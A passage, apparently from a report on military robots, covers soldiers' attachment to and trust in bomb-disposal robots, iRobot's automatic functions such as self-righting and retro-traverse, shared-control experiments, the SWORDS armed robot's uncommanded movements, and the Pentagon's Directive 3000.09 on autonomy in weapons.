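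These complaints fit the repair figures, and they matter as much to the question of trust as the affection does. Brady, who coaxed Elly, also said that no two robots were the same. Each "has its quirks", such as looser or tighter controls, and an operator got to know them. Mark Del Giorno, an engineer at General Dynamics Robotic Systems, had made the same point about an Army test vehicle in Popular Science's *Robots Go to War* (2005). He said that people begin to see a personality in each robot, but that it really comes from something like slightly loose steering.

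An operator who knows that a robot pulls to the left has a more accurate idea of what it can do than one who thinks all TALONs are alike. Lee and See call this specific trust, and it is part of being well calibrated. The name on a robot's arm may also help by reminding everyone which machine has the loose arm joint. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody tested whether operators with named robots predicted faults any better. Familiarity is less useful when faults are unpredictable. An operator can learn to correct for loose steering, but can learn only general caution from a robot that spins at random.

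Familiarity can also lead operators to misjudge a robot. Sergeant Michael Maxson, whose company had promoted Sgt. Talon, told Garreau that nothing bad ever happened when that robot was working. It once broke down during a mission, and the robot sent in its place was blown to pieces. "It's like he shut down because he knew something bad would happen," Maxson said. He probably did not mean it literally, but he was describing a breakdown, normally a reason to trust a machine less, as a sign of good judgement. An operator who really believed that would be overlooking a fault out of affection.

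### Whether attachment changed decisions

When Carpenter's study appeared, much of the coverage left out the complaints. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Professor of Robot Love* introduced it as evidence that soldiers often name robots and "even fall in love" with them. Harper's reported that American soldiers "were growing too attached" to their battlefield robots. ISPR's *Our evolving relationships with robots* (2016), which introduced an interview about her book, raised the possibility that people in general might become overattached. "Too attached" implies harm, presumably that soldiers would hold a robot back when they should send it, or endanger themselves to save it.

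Carpenter asked operators whether danger to the robot affected their decisions, and they said it did not. Rashad, who had seen a lot of combat in the Army, said that they used robots because robots were expendable. Brady answered "yes and no". He would always rather lose the robot than put a person in a bomb suit, and he did not think he would miss a particular robot, since the team had spares. But if he lost a robot after four months of working with it, he would have "to learn a whole new robot".

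The "yes" in that answer is about skill. A replacement would have different quirks, or might be another model with different controls, and Brady would be slower and clumsier beside a live bomb until he had learned them. Preferring to keep the familiar robot out of unnecessary danger is sensible if there is another way to do the job. It would become a problem only if a team accepted more risk to people to avoid the inconvenience of a replacement, and none of the operators Carpenter quotes described doing that.

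If attachment did affect the technicians' decisions, they might not have noticed or might not have told Carpenter. People are poor judges of what influences their decisions, and an experienced technician is unlikely to admit to a stranger that he hesitated over a machine. Carpenter left the question open for this sort of reason. She wrote that emotional attachment may affect decision-making, but she found less information about this than about the feelings themselves and recommended further research.

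Figures from Iraq give some independent support to the operators' account. Operators sent robots on 30,000 missions and lost 150, which would be surprising if they had commonly kept their robots out of danger. The project office also recorded that the standard procedure in 2006 was to send a robot first, and that technicians wore bomb suits only where the terrain stopped the robot. However, the office supplied the robots and so had an interest in saying this, and overall figures cannot rule out a few bad decisions.

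Even the run under machine gun fire, if it happened, could have had a practical motive rather than love for the robot. Jeremy's team sometimes had to walk towards a bomb to recover a stuck robot. A robot cost more than $100,000, and a team without one would have to approach the next bomb on foot. A soldier might run 50 metres for any equipment that was that expensive and kept the team away from bombs. The decision could still have been terrible, but the cause would be a shortage of robots, which the military can fix by supplying more.

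### Surveys and experiments

Kolb's 2012 web survey of 746 soldiers, which Carpenter summarises, compared soldiers' bonds with robots to the bonds they form with each other in combat. It did not establish that soldiers become emotionally attached to robots, or that working with robots in combat strengthens the bond, although Kolb thought the stress of combat might help a bond to form. The survey had more than 30 times as many participants as Carpenter's study, so it is a useful check on the anecdotes. But it was done at only one point in time, so it could not follow attachment as it develops over months.

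Laboratory work makes it more plausible that the feelings are real. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2012), again in Carpenter's account, showed people videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, being either tortured or treated normally. Participants reported negative feelings about the torture, and those who had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand had stronger physical reactions to both videos than those who had not. Familiarity apparently strengthened people's responses to the robot however it was treated. But participants had no chance to save Pleo, and saving it would have required no sacrifice. A toy dinosaur is also designed to be appealing in a way that a TALON is not.

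Chandler and Schwarz (2010) came closer to the Scooby-Doo story, finding that people are less willing to replace an object when they think of it as alive. This could explain why a technician would refuse a new robot that worked well, but it does not show that he would have refused to send the old one to the bomb. To test that, an experimenter would have to give trained operators a dangerous task and a choice between a familiar robot, an unfamiliar one and a person, and see whether they held back the familiar robot more often than its abilities justified.

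### Relying on a machine that decided almost nothing

The robots these operators described made very few decisions for them to trust. Hector said that a robot "doesn't make its own decisions". Wade mentioned a few preset functions on the PackBot, such as folding the arm into its travelling position, but the operator had to start them. Carpenter calls the machines semi-autonomous, which is accurate only in this narrow sense. Brady was controlling Elly when he coaxed the robot through a delicate job, so he was in effect encouraging himself.

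Her study is therefore evidence about reliance on a tool. It shows that people can depend heavily on a machine they find exasperating, because the alternative is to walk up to the bomb. It cannot show whether the same people would believe a robot's report that an object was harmless. Carpenter did not distinguish trust from reliance in this way herself, and borrowed a definition in which trust is a form of reliance. By Lee and See's distinction, Aaron and Mino seem to have relied on their robots more than they trusted them.

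Simon warned about the opposite problem, that an operator may not know a robot's limits. Others thought that teams with good robots might get too little practice at solving problems without them. Both are familiar worries about any useful tool, and Simon proposed more training with the robot as the remedy.

The operators who discussed better robots mostly wanted them to have more capable bodies. Jed, who had served on a committee that reviewed military equipment, had thought about this more than most. His ideal was a complete human avatar that he could control remotely, with all his own abilities and perhaps a few bionic improvements.

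Omar, another operator, liked having some automatic functions, provided that none of them started without his order. Engineers had asked his community about various features, and he gave the example of a robot that could right itself after tipping over. He said it was great that the robot could do this, but he did not want it to happen until he gave the command. He did not explain why, but a sudden movement could be dangerous when the robot is lying next to a bomb.

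## The first automatic functions on bomb disposal robots

Omar wanted a robot that would right itself only on his order, but iRobot's engineers had already designed one that could also right itself without an order. *Autonomous Behaviors for a Remote Vehicle* (Phillips, Rudakevych et al., 2012) describes this and about a dozen other automatic functions for robots such as PackBot. It is a patent application whose text goes back to filings from 2007 and 2008. A patent application shows what a company's engineers had worked out, which may be much more than the company sold.

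Each function in their design is a small program with a starting condition. When the condition is met, the program requests control of the motors it needs from another program, the arbiter, which grants the highest-priority request. Obstacle avoidance ranks above stair climbing, for example, because hitting something is usually worse than failing to climb a step.

### Self-righting

PackBot has a pair of short tracked flippers that can turn in a full circle. Tilt sensors detect which way up the robot is. If it has overturned, the software picks a sequence of flipper and arm movements and runs it until the robot is back on its tracks.

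*Mobile Robot and Method of Operating Thereof* (Field, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012), another iRobot patent application, describes how an upside-down robot uses its flippers to right itself. The flippers start folded alongside the body. They swing down and away from it, press against the ground and lift the body on end, then keep turning until the body passes the vertical and falls the right way up. The software also moves the arm to keep the robot's centre of gravity within the circle that the flippers sweep.

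An operator can start or stop the self-righting by command, but Phillips and colleagues also let it start automatically because an overturned robot may be lying on its antennas and might never receive the command. However, the tilt sensor that triggers it cannot detect a nearby bomb, so the robot might right itself next to one.

### Retro-traverse

Retro-traverse drives a robot back along the path it came by. As the robot moves, its software records waypoints, each with a position and a time. To keep the list short, it adds a waypoint only if both a minimum time and a minimum distance separate it from the last one. If no control signal arrives for a set period, the software joins the waypoints into a path, latest first, and drives the robot along it until the signal returns. The operator can also order the robot back.

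Suppose a robot drives from a truck to a building at half a metre per second and turns left into a corridor. It records a waypoint every 10 seconds. In the table, the first coordinate is the distance in metres from the truck towards the building, and the second is the distance along the corridor.

| Time | Position | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | (0, 0) | Truck |
| 10 s | (5, 0) | Open ground |
| 20 s | (10, 0) | Entrance to the corridor |
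| 30 s | (10, 5) | Corridor |
| 40 s | (10, 10) | Corridor |
| 46 s | (10, 13) | Signal fails and the robot stops |

After five seconds without a signal, the software sets a return path through (10, 13), (10, 10), (10, 5), (10, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 0). The path is 23 metres long and would take 46 seconds. But if the signal comes back at (10, 5), the operator regains control there, after the robot has driven 8 metres in 16 seconds.

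The times matter if the signal fails again. The robot kept recording waypoints on its way back, including one at (10, 8), 61 seconds after the start. Suppose the operator drives up the corridor again, passes (10, 10) and loses the link. If the robot followed every waypoint in the list, it would return to (10, 10), continue to (10, 8), and then go back up the corridor to the waypoint it recorded at (10, 10) on its first trip. To prevent this, the software stores the start and end times of every return, here 51 and 67 seconds, and ignores waypoints recorded between them.

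The robot aims for a point about a metre ahead on the path, because steering straight at each waypoint would make it swerve. Where the path bends sharply, the software shortens that distance so the robot doesn't cut the corner.

These functions depend on the robot's estimate of its own position. Phillips and colleagues put the error of a satellite receiver at 2 to 4 metres, which is too much for finding a doorway, and satellite signals are weak indoors. Inside a building, the software has to count track rotations and measure changes in direction with an inertial sensor, which drifts by up to one degree per minute. After five minutes in the corridor, the heading could be wrong by up to 5 degrees. Over the 13 metres back to the entrance, a 5-degree error would put the robot 1.1 metres to one side (13 × sin 5°), so it would hit the corridor wall well before reaching the entrance.

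Slipping tracks cause a different error. If they slip by 10% on the way back, the robot has driven only 11.7 metres when its count reaches 13, so it turns towards the truck 1.3 metres too early and drives into the wall. Field and colleagues deal with part of the drift by measuring the inertial sensor's false reading whenever the robot stands still. Phillips and colleagues also suggest that the robot follow something it left behind, such as its own optical fibre or a line of spray paint.

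The list contains only places where the robot has been, so even a perfect position estimate doesn't help if somebody has since closed a door or parked a car across the path. A robot with a stereo camera or laser scanner can detect the obstacle and may find a way round it. Without such a sensor, the robot will push against the door and stay stranded.

The return can also be dangerous. If a robot loses contact while holding a bomb, retro-traverse will carry the bomb back towards the operator. Field and colleagues limit this risk. Their robot has to return only as far as a place where it previously had a signal, and it can stop at a set distance from the operator.

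### Cruise control and click-to-drive

With cruise control, the operator sets a speed and a heading and the robot holds them, correcting itself when a bump or a slipping track pushes it off course. The version Phillips and colleagues describe also corrects for video delay. Suppose the robot is turning right at 20 degrees per second and the operator, looking at a picture half a second old, asks for a heading 30 degrees to the right. By then the robot has already turned 10 of those degrees. A simple controller would add another 30 and overshoot, but this one measures the new heading from where the robot was pointing when the camera took the picture, so it turns the robot only 20 degrees more.

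Click-to-drive requires even less input, since the operator only marks a point in the camera image. In a second iRobot patent also called *Autonomous Behaviors for a Remote Vehicle* (Phillips, Powers and colleagues, 2013), the software converts the marked pixel into a line running out from the camera, finds where that line meets the ground, calculates the direction to that point and drives the robot there. If the camera is at height *h* and the line points down at an angle *a* below the horizontal, the distance on flat ground is *h* / tan *a*.

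A line from a camera 40 centimetres above the ground meets the ground 4.6 metres away if it points 5 degrees below the horizontal, and 5.7 metres away if it points 4 degrees below. This one-degree difference, which a slight slope or a tilted chassis could easily cause, moves the destination by more than a metre, so the operator has to keep watching and be ready to take over.

### Helping with the arm

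The arm's simplest automatic function is to move to a preset pose, such as folded for travel, which the software stores as a set of joint angles.

A more useful automatic function lets the operator steer the gripper directly. In the older method, each control moves one joint, so the operator has to move several joints together by different amounts to push the gripper in a straight line. For an arm with two links of length *L* and an elbow bent by an angle *θ* from straight, the distance *r* from shoulder to gripper is given by *r*² = 2*L*²(1 + cos *θ*). With 60-centimetre links, moving the gripper straight out from 80 to 90 centimetres requires the operator to straighten the elbow by about 14 degrees while turning the shoulder by 7. The next 10 centimetres require 16 degrees at the elbow and 8 at the shoulder.

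Software can solve these equations many times a second while the operator simply pushes a stick forward. Phillips and colleagues' software interprets the push from the camera's point of view, so "forward" means deeper into the picture however the arm is folded. A second camera follows the gripper automatically. The system is more an aid to teleoperation than a replacement for it, because the operator still commands every movement of the gripper.

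With click-to-grip, the operator marks the same object in the views from two cameras, and the software works out where the object is, moves the gripper there and closes it. In one version, the gripper covers only half the estimated distance and waits for another click, in case the estimate is too high. Starting 80 centimetres away, it would be 40 centimetres from the object after one click, 20 after two and 10 after three. This is slower than a single movement, but the operator can correct the aim at each step.

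### Functions that started by themselves

Phillips, Powers and colleagues list what starts each function:

| Started by a sensor reading | Started by the operator |
|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance (obstacle detected) | Cruise control |
| Self-righting (tilt) | Click-to-drive |
| Retro-traverse (lost signal) | Click-to-grip |
| Automatic flippers (speed) | Preset arm poses |
| | Preset sequences of actions |
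| | Stair climbing |
| | Speed boost |
| | Quick brake |

Movement without a command came to these robots mainly as a safety feature. The first three functions in the left-hand column respond to something that could damage or strand the robot, and in two of those cases the operator may be unable to give a command. Nearly all the functions that make the work quicker or less tiring need a command, even though some, such as stair climbing, are more complicated than retro-traverse.

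That made it easy to accept one function at a time, but the functions can also run one after another. Suppose a robot tips over in a corridor and lands on its antennas. It rights itself, but the concrete walls still block its signal, so it drives back the way it came. When the picture returns, the operator finds the robot several metres from where it lost contact. Both movements were sensible, but the operator did not order them and could not have stopped them.

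In the iRobot design, functions triggered by a sensor reading are on by default when the robot powers up, and an operator who does not want them has to switch them off. Someone in Omar's position would need to know this before driving the robot up to a bomb.

### What reached operators

Preset arm poses certainly reached operators. Wade mentioned them to Carpenter, and three students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute confirmed them in *Enabling Semi-Autonomous Manipulation on iRobot's PackBot* (Gwozdz, Morin and Mowris, 2014), a project iRobot sponsored. The students called the PackBot of that year "a fully teleoperated robot" and wrote that the operator controlled the whole arm by hand, apart from a few preset poses. iRobot had applied to patent click-to-grip six years earlier.

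The students built their own version of that function. A 3D sensor on the robot found cylinders, and the screen showed those within the gripper's reach in green and the others in red. A single click made the arm pick one up. The students presented it as a proof of concept that needed more work before it could go into a commercial PackBot.

Automatic driving was further along. The students wrote that some navigation functions were already on sale, and Phillips and colleagues describe an optional add-on computer, with a satellite receiver and inertial sensor, that plugged into a bomb disposal PackBot and ran retro-traverse. But retro-traverse cannot have been in general use, because the Defense Science Board's 2012 complaint about neglected functions covered automatic return.

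The US Navy's bomb disposal technology division also paid for a driving aid from NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University. NREC's *EOD Robot Operator Assist* describes a ring of small cameras that gives a view all round the robot, a nodding laser scanner that detects obstacles, and "click and go" driving on a touch screen. The operator can take control at any point. NREC does not indicate that bomb disposal teams received the kit.

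Some of these functions are now sold as ordinary features. Boston Dynamics' *Render Safe and Reduce Risk with Spot* promotes the company's four-legged robot for bomb disposal, citing its ability to avoid obstacles in cluttered rooms and climb stairs. If Spot falls over, it rights itself "at the operator's command", as Omar wanted. This is a sales pitch, and it remains unclear which functions the US Army and Navy have accepted on the bomb disposal robots they bought after PackBot and TALON. In a booklet branded by the robot maker FLIR, Breaking Defense quotes a contributor who hopes the next decade will bring a network that shows people what is happening across the battlefield, so that an EOD technician or a commander can decide faster.

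### Who should drive?

Researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory ran the most informative early tests of shared driving. Their software had four modes. In "tele" mode the operator did everything, and in "autonomous" mode the operator only assigned tasks. The experiments compared the two intermediate modes, "safe" and "shared". In "safe" mode the operator drove and the robot prevented collisions, while in "shared" mode the robot found its own way and the operator occasionally stepped in with the joystick.

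In safe mode, the software limits the robot to the fastest speed from which it could still stop about two inches (5 centimetres) from the nearest obstacle. A robot that can brake at 1 metre per second squared may travel at 1 metre per second when it has half a metre to stop in, but at only half that speed when it has 12.5 centimetres.

*Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments, all with volunteers who had no special training. In the first, 107 visitors to a science fair, whose average age was 14, each had 60 seconds to find five objects in a small arena, including two mannequins, a stuffed dog and a mock bomb. Those in shared mode found 2.87 objects on average and those in safe mode found 2.35, a statistically significant difference.

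In the third, more demanding experiment, twenty teams of six, nearly all school pupils, had to find three mannequins in a maze. Two people drove, two navigated from a map and two worked the camera. Teams in shared mode took 467 seconds on average, and teams in safe mode took 641. The shared mode teams also made fewer driving errors, 16.8 against 25.1. An error meant pushing the joystick in a direction that the robot had already blocked. Most of that gap comes from the difference in time, because the two groups made almost the same number of errors per minute, 2.2 in shared mode and 2.3 in safe mode.

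These results support letting a robot drive itself in a cluttered indoor space when the operator is a beginner. They are weaker evidence about bomb disposal. Neither experiment included pure teleoperation, which was how technicians in Iraq actually worked, and a technician with hundreds of missions drives far better than a teenager with no practice. Marble, Few and Bruemmer (2005) acknowledge in *I Want What You've Got* that their own guidelines call for testing with people similar to the eventual users, but they defend using beginners because the software was meant for many different jobs. By then they had transferred it to Army and Navy robots.

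The second experiment is relevant to the weak radio links that made retro-traverse attractive. Sixty-four visitors to a science centre explored a maze in safe mode, half of them with video and half with a three-dimensional map that the robot drew as it went. The two groups explored about the same area, but the map group made fewer errors, 11.0 compared with 14.3. The interface with the map needed 64,000 bits per second, while the video alone needed 3 million. A robot that sends a map might therefore stay under control where one that sends video would lose contact, although a technician looking for a tripwire would still need the video.

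### The fight for control

An earlier version of shared mode had a function that automatically started freeing the robot when it got stuck. In *Lessons learned from usability tests with a collaborative cognitive workspace*, Marble, Bruemmer and Few (2003) had people search a building using software that included this function. Bruemmer and colleagues later recounted that most participants felt well in control, but some said the robot's actions confused them. Video recordings showed that the confusion arose when the robot began to free itself and the person at the joystick, not realising what was happening, steered against it. Bruemmer and colleagues call this a "fight for control". They changed the software so that the robot needed the operator's permission before freeing itself.

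Requiring approval moved the function from level 6 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale to level 5, where the machine acts only if a person approves. The designers gave up a little automation because an unexplained movement was worse than a short wait. An operator can usually still respond when a robot is stuck, unlike when it has lost its signal.

Safe mode could also confuse operators. When a robot drives up to a door, the frame leaves the camera's view well before the robot reaches it. The operator sees the next room and pushes forward, but the robot doesn't move because the frame is still in its way. The software is right, but its decision looks wrong on the screen. Marble and colleagues argue that people trust a system more when it both performs and fails predictably, and this behavior was not predictable to the operator.

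By contrast, several drivers in the team experiment refused to turn when their human teammates told them to, saying that it was better to let the robot choose the path. Others overrode the robot. Bruemmer and colleagues did not record who was right, so these stories cannot show whether the drivers' trust was well calibrated, but they show that it could develop within about ten minutes.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) were still studying this problem, which they called "conflict for control", 18 years after the first Idaho tests, in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*. The British Ministry of Defence helped to fund their work. Sharing control also does not always make the work easier. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared it with switching between manual and automatic driving, for people who had to spot animals in a forest while steering a robot, and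 found no significant difference in workload or in which method people preferred.

### Why the arm and the firing circuit stayed manual

Operators could use the most help with the arm. Gwozdz and colleagues call it one of the harder parts of the robot to control. They cite a study of the robots sent to the World Trade Center in 2001, which found that operators spent 54% of their time working out what state the robot was in, including the position of its arm. Software that plans the arm's movements can help. In *Experimental Assessment of Human–Robot Teaming for Multi-step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, 12 expert users carried out tasks with a two-armed robot. With such software, they took about as long as they did by direct control, but had fewer collisions, had to re-grip objects less often and reported a lower workload.

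A collision that would cause only a few seconds' delay in a laboratory could set off a bomb in the field. The iRobot software used a geometric model of the robot to keep the arm from hitting the robot's body, and an imaginary floor to keep the arm off the ground, but it had no model of the bomb. The gripper was supposed to stop if it met an unexpected obstacle, but by then it might already have pulled a wire. The students' system could recognise a cylinder, but a technician has to judge what is inside it and what might be attached to it.

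More capable arms also have drawbacks. Bosscher, a robotics engineer, told Intersec (2019) that more complexity generally means more points of failure, and that the most powerful British disruptors recoil about as hard as a .50 calibre gun. An elaborate arm has to withstand that recoil and still place the disruptor accurately.

Technicians may not have chosen to keep controlling the arm manually, though. As late as 2014, nobody sold them a PackBot that could pick things up by itself, so most never had the chance to refuse one. Omar's comments suggest that they would have accepted help from software as long as it acted only on command. A trial with working technicians and realistic dummy bombs could settle the question.

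The firing circuit is different, because iRobot's engineers deliberately built the human decision into the hardware. iRobot offered customers a "Safe Firing System" for setting off a disruptor electrically, listed in its accessory catalogue, *Mounts and Disrupters*. *Remote digital firing system* (Rudakevych, Ciholas and Pack, 2013) describes how such a system works. The operator puts a physical key, which carries the identity of one particular robot, into the control unit. The unit sends an encrypted command, and the robot checks the code before it arms the circuit and fires.

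The key suits the way bomb disposal teams work, with one person responsible for both loading and firing the disruptor. A technician who takes the key when walking out to load the robot can be sure that nobody at the control unit will fire the disruptor by mistake. Firing always needs a person's command, but in the 2013 patent, which extends the system to weapons with a trigger, the safety catch and trigger can return to the safe position by themselves after a power failure, a short circuit or an emergency stop.

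## Armed robots and the rules on using force, 2004 to 2026

Putting a machine gun on a bomb disposal robot required no new autonomy, because a soldier aimed and fired the gun by remote control. Engineers at Foster-Miller and at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons centre in New Jersey, mounted the gun on a TALON, the robot that technicians were driving up to bombs in Iraq. They called the armed version SWORDS. The Army eventually sent three to Iraq, where nobody used them as their makers had intended.

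### A TALON with a machine gun

The idea of arming the TALON came from soldiers who liked the bomb disposal robots and wanted weapons on them, according to Bob Quinn, who ran the TALON business at Foster-Miller (*Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, Los Angeles Times, January 2005). The work took six months and about $2 million. Each armed robot cost $200,000, nearly twice as much as the bomb disposal robots the Pentagon had been buying.

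The SWORDS operator, who could be half a mile (800 metres) away, watched video from the robot's cameras, identified a target and pressed a button to fire. SWORDS was still purely teleoperated, which is level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. With the lighter of its two possible machine guns, it carried about 350 rounds, enough for 28 seconds of continuous fire.

Its makers also promoted its accuracy. Quinn, who was selling the robot, claimed that a soldier who could hit a basketball at 300 metres could use SWORDS to hit a nickel, which is less than a tenth as wide. There was good reason to expect some improvement, because the mount held the gun steady and firing it electronically removed the errors people make when they pull a trigger.

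The Army sent armed robots to Iraq about two years later than it had planned. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a Naval War College paper, quotes a 2004 report that soldiers might have armed robots "by early next year". In January 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 to Iraq that spring, after a year of tests for malfunctions and resistance to radio jamming. SWORDS received its safety certification in 2006, and the three robots reached Iraq in June 2007.

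Magnuson reports in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that once the armed robots were in Iraq, Army leaders were not comfortable sending them on combat missions. Soldiers kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags. Quinn asked why the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod. According to a statement from the Army's robot project office, which Shay reproduces, an infantry division used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat.

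Quinn also described a "chicken or the egg" problem: nobody had worked out tactics for armed ground robots, and nobody could until the Army had enough of them to train with. The Army authorised 80 more under an urgent request, but its acquisition office did not seek the money, and Foster-Miller never built them.

### What moved, and when

Kevin Fahey, the Army executive responsible for ground combat systems, told a robotics conference in 2008 that the SWORDS turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, he said, but "everybody lost confidence in it". He partly blamed the Army's rush to develop the robot under an urgent request, without thorough engineering.

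Foster-Miller's account was more reassuring. In Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*, company spokeswoman Cynthia Black lists three movements that no operator had commanded. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. The third happened when a motor failed on a slope and the robot slid backwards downhill. The company added backup circuits and double soldering to address the electrical faults. It said all three incidents happened before the safety certification.

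Almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson gave a different account in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*. In this version, one robot's chassis moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers, shortly before the three robots left for Iraq.

Fahey and Magnuson could be describing the same event, since a gun turns with the chassis beneath it. But a demonstration shortly before June 2007 would probably have come after the 2006 certification, and by the company's count there were no uncommanded movements after certification. Either the demonstration was earlier than Magnuson's account suggests or the company's list was incomplete. The Army never publicly explained what had happened. *Popular Mechanics*, which had first reported Fahey's remarks, went back to the manufacturer and concluded that the "technical issues" remained a mystery, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The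 Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*.

By then the story had become exaggerated. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) joked that the robots had turned on their masters, and reported that one had apparently tried to aim at the soldiers around it. But it quoted Fahey as saying only that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". *Popular Mechanics* had also reported that the Army pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately. The manufacturer and the Army's programme manager denied this, according to *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), and Fahey confirmed that SWORDS was still deployed.

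At least one armed robot therefore moved without a command, probably before it reached Iraq. Both the Army and the manufacturer denied that the gun could fire, or had fired, without an order. There is no good evidence that a gun swung towards American soldiers in Iraq. SWORDS had no software for choosing targets, so even if a loose wire had swung the barrel towards a soldier, the robot would not have been aiming at anyone.

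### Why a small movement cost so much trust

For years, bomb disposal technicians like those Carpenter interviewed had put up with lost signals and robots that spun in circles. SWORDS was an armed version of the TALON, one of the robots they relied on, but a few uncommanded movements helped keep it behind sandbags.

A small movement by an armed robot could be lethal. If the barrel points at a doorway 100 metres away and the chassis turns by 5 degrees, the point of aim shifts by almost 9 metres, which could be the distance between an enemy in the doorway and a friendly soldier beside the building. The lighter gun fires more than 12 rounds a second, so if the robot moves while the operator is firing, a half-second delay in the link means about six stray rounds. A lost signal is usually less alarming because a purely remote-controlled robot tends to stop.

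Technicians and officers also had different alternatives to the robot. A technician without a working robot might have to walk up to the bomb. An officer who doubted SWORDS could send soldiers with rifles, as the Army always had, or follow Quinn's suggestion and use a tripod. So technicians relied on robots they did not entirely trust, while officers could act on their doubts. Fahey's "everybody" may not have included the soldiers who operated SWORDS, whose views are not on record.

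Lack of trust may not have been the only reason for keeping the robots still. *Gun-toting robots*, another article in *National Defense*, gives "involuntary movements" as one of several reasons and points out that a child with a baseball bat could have defeated the robot. Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel, opposed armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan for reasons that did not depend on technical faults. She argued that the robots made violations of the laws of war more likely, undermined the effort to defeat the insurgency and conflicted with the ethics of the military profession.

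Fahey had warned that one really bad accident could keep armed robots out of the field for 10 to 20 years. No such accident happened, but almost a decade after SWORDS arrived in Iraq, the US military still had no armed ground robots in its inventory. MAARS, the successor to SWORDS, had a machine gun and grenade launchers and performed as intended at a demonstration in 2010. Experimenters have since studied how trust recovers after a machine fails, but SWORDS was kept behind sandbags, which left little chance for trust in it to recover.

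### Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 had the opposite problem: commands did not always reach it. It is a tracked vehicle the size of a small tank, armed with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles and controlled remotely by a crew in a truck. Russia tested it in Syria. In 2018 a researcher from a Russian defence ministry institute described the results at a conference, and the press reported them widely. Operators had lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The control link worked over only a few hundred metres among buildings, and the cannon sometimes fired late or not at all.

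Russia reportedly accepted the Uran-9 into service early in 2019 anyway. An army can buy a vehicle and then seldom use it, so its acceptance does not show that Russian soldiers trusted the Uran-9 more than American officers trusted SWORDS.

Uncommanded movement gives designers a reason to keep a machine simple and have it act only on orders, but lost links give them a reason to automate it, since a cannon that sits idle for an hour and a half is useless to its owner and easy to capture. CSIS describes dependence on a continuous link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, and heavy jamming in Ukraine has made this dependence a pressing problem for armed robots there.

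### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, five years after SWORDS reached Iraq. The first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, normally needs no senior review.

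SWORDS would not have needed that review, because a person selected every target and fired every shot. The directive's testing rules would have been more relevant, because they require realistic tests of hardware and software to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive defines failures to include malfunctions, so a gun that moved by itself would count even if it never fired.

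The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the earlier version but kept its basic structure. Some of the changes directly affect ground robots.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised automatic defence without senior review | Crewed vehicles and installations, but never selecting people as targets | Uncrewed vehicles as well, against equipment only |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not select new targets | No separate rule |
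| Changes after the first operational tests | Retesting of every new operating state | Retesting as the Pentagon's director of operational testing directs |
| Artificial intelligence | No separate rules | Ethical principles and tests of robustness |

Under the new exemption, an armed ground robot could have a gun that automatically shot down drones attacking it, with a soldier supervising, and still not need senior review.

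Even without the rule on lost communications, a robot designed to start choosing its own targets when its radio failed would need senior approval unless an exemption covered it, because it would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. But designers no longer have a plain instruction for when contact is lost and an operator is least able to intervene.

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) says that the Pentagon is serious about having a process, but that the directive is an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

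### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase does not require a human in the loop. Neither version defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation.

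The 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else break off or request further input. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Operators must have feedback on what the system is doing, a clear way to switch functions on and off, and training in its limits.

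These duties would have helped the people in the Idaho experiments who fought the joystick because they did not realise the robot was freeing itself. But the directive does not specify how long an operator must have to examine a target, how many robots one person may supervise or how much of the operator's information may come from the machine. An operator could have only a few seconds to accept or reject a mark on a screen even if every duty were met.

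The operator may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, for example a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched at such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original group. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank could have driven 10 kilometres since a person last judged it to be a target.

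### Adding functions one at a time

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon do much of the targeting. An army could start with a remotely fired gun like SWORDS and automate one function after another.

| Function added | What the operator still does | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Following a target that the operator has selected | Finds, identifies and selects the target, and fires | No |
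| Finding and identifying possible targets | Selects one and fires | No |
| Choosing when to fire at a selected target | Selects the target | No |
| Selecting targets and firing at them | Watches and can stop the gun | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

After the third addition, the operator no longer searches for targets, identifies them, aims or decides when to shoot. The operator still makes one decision, based mostly on information from the machine. The operator is still in the loop, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

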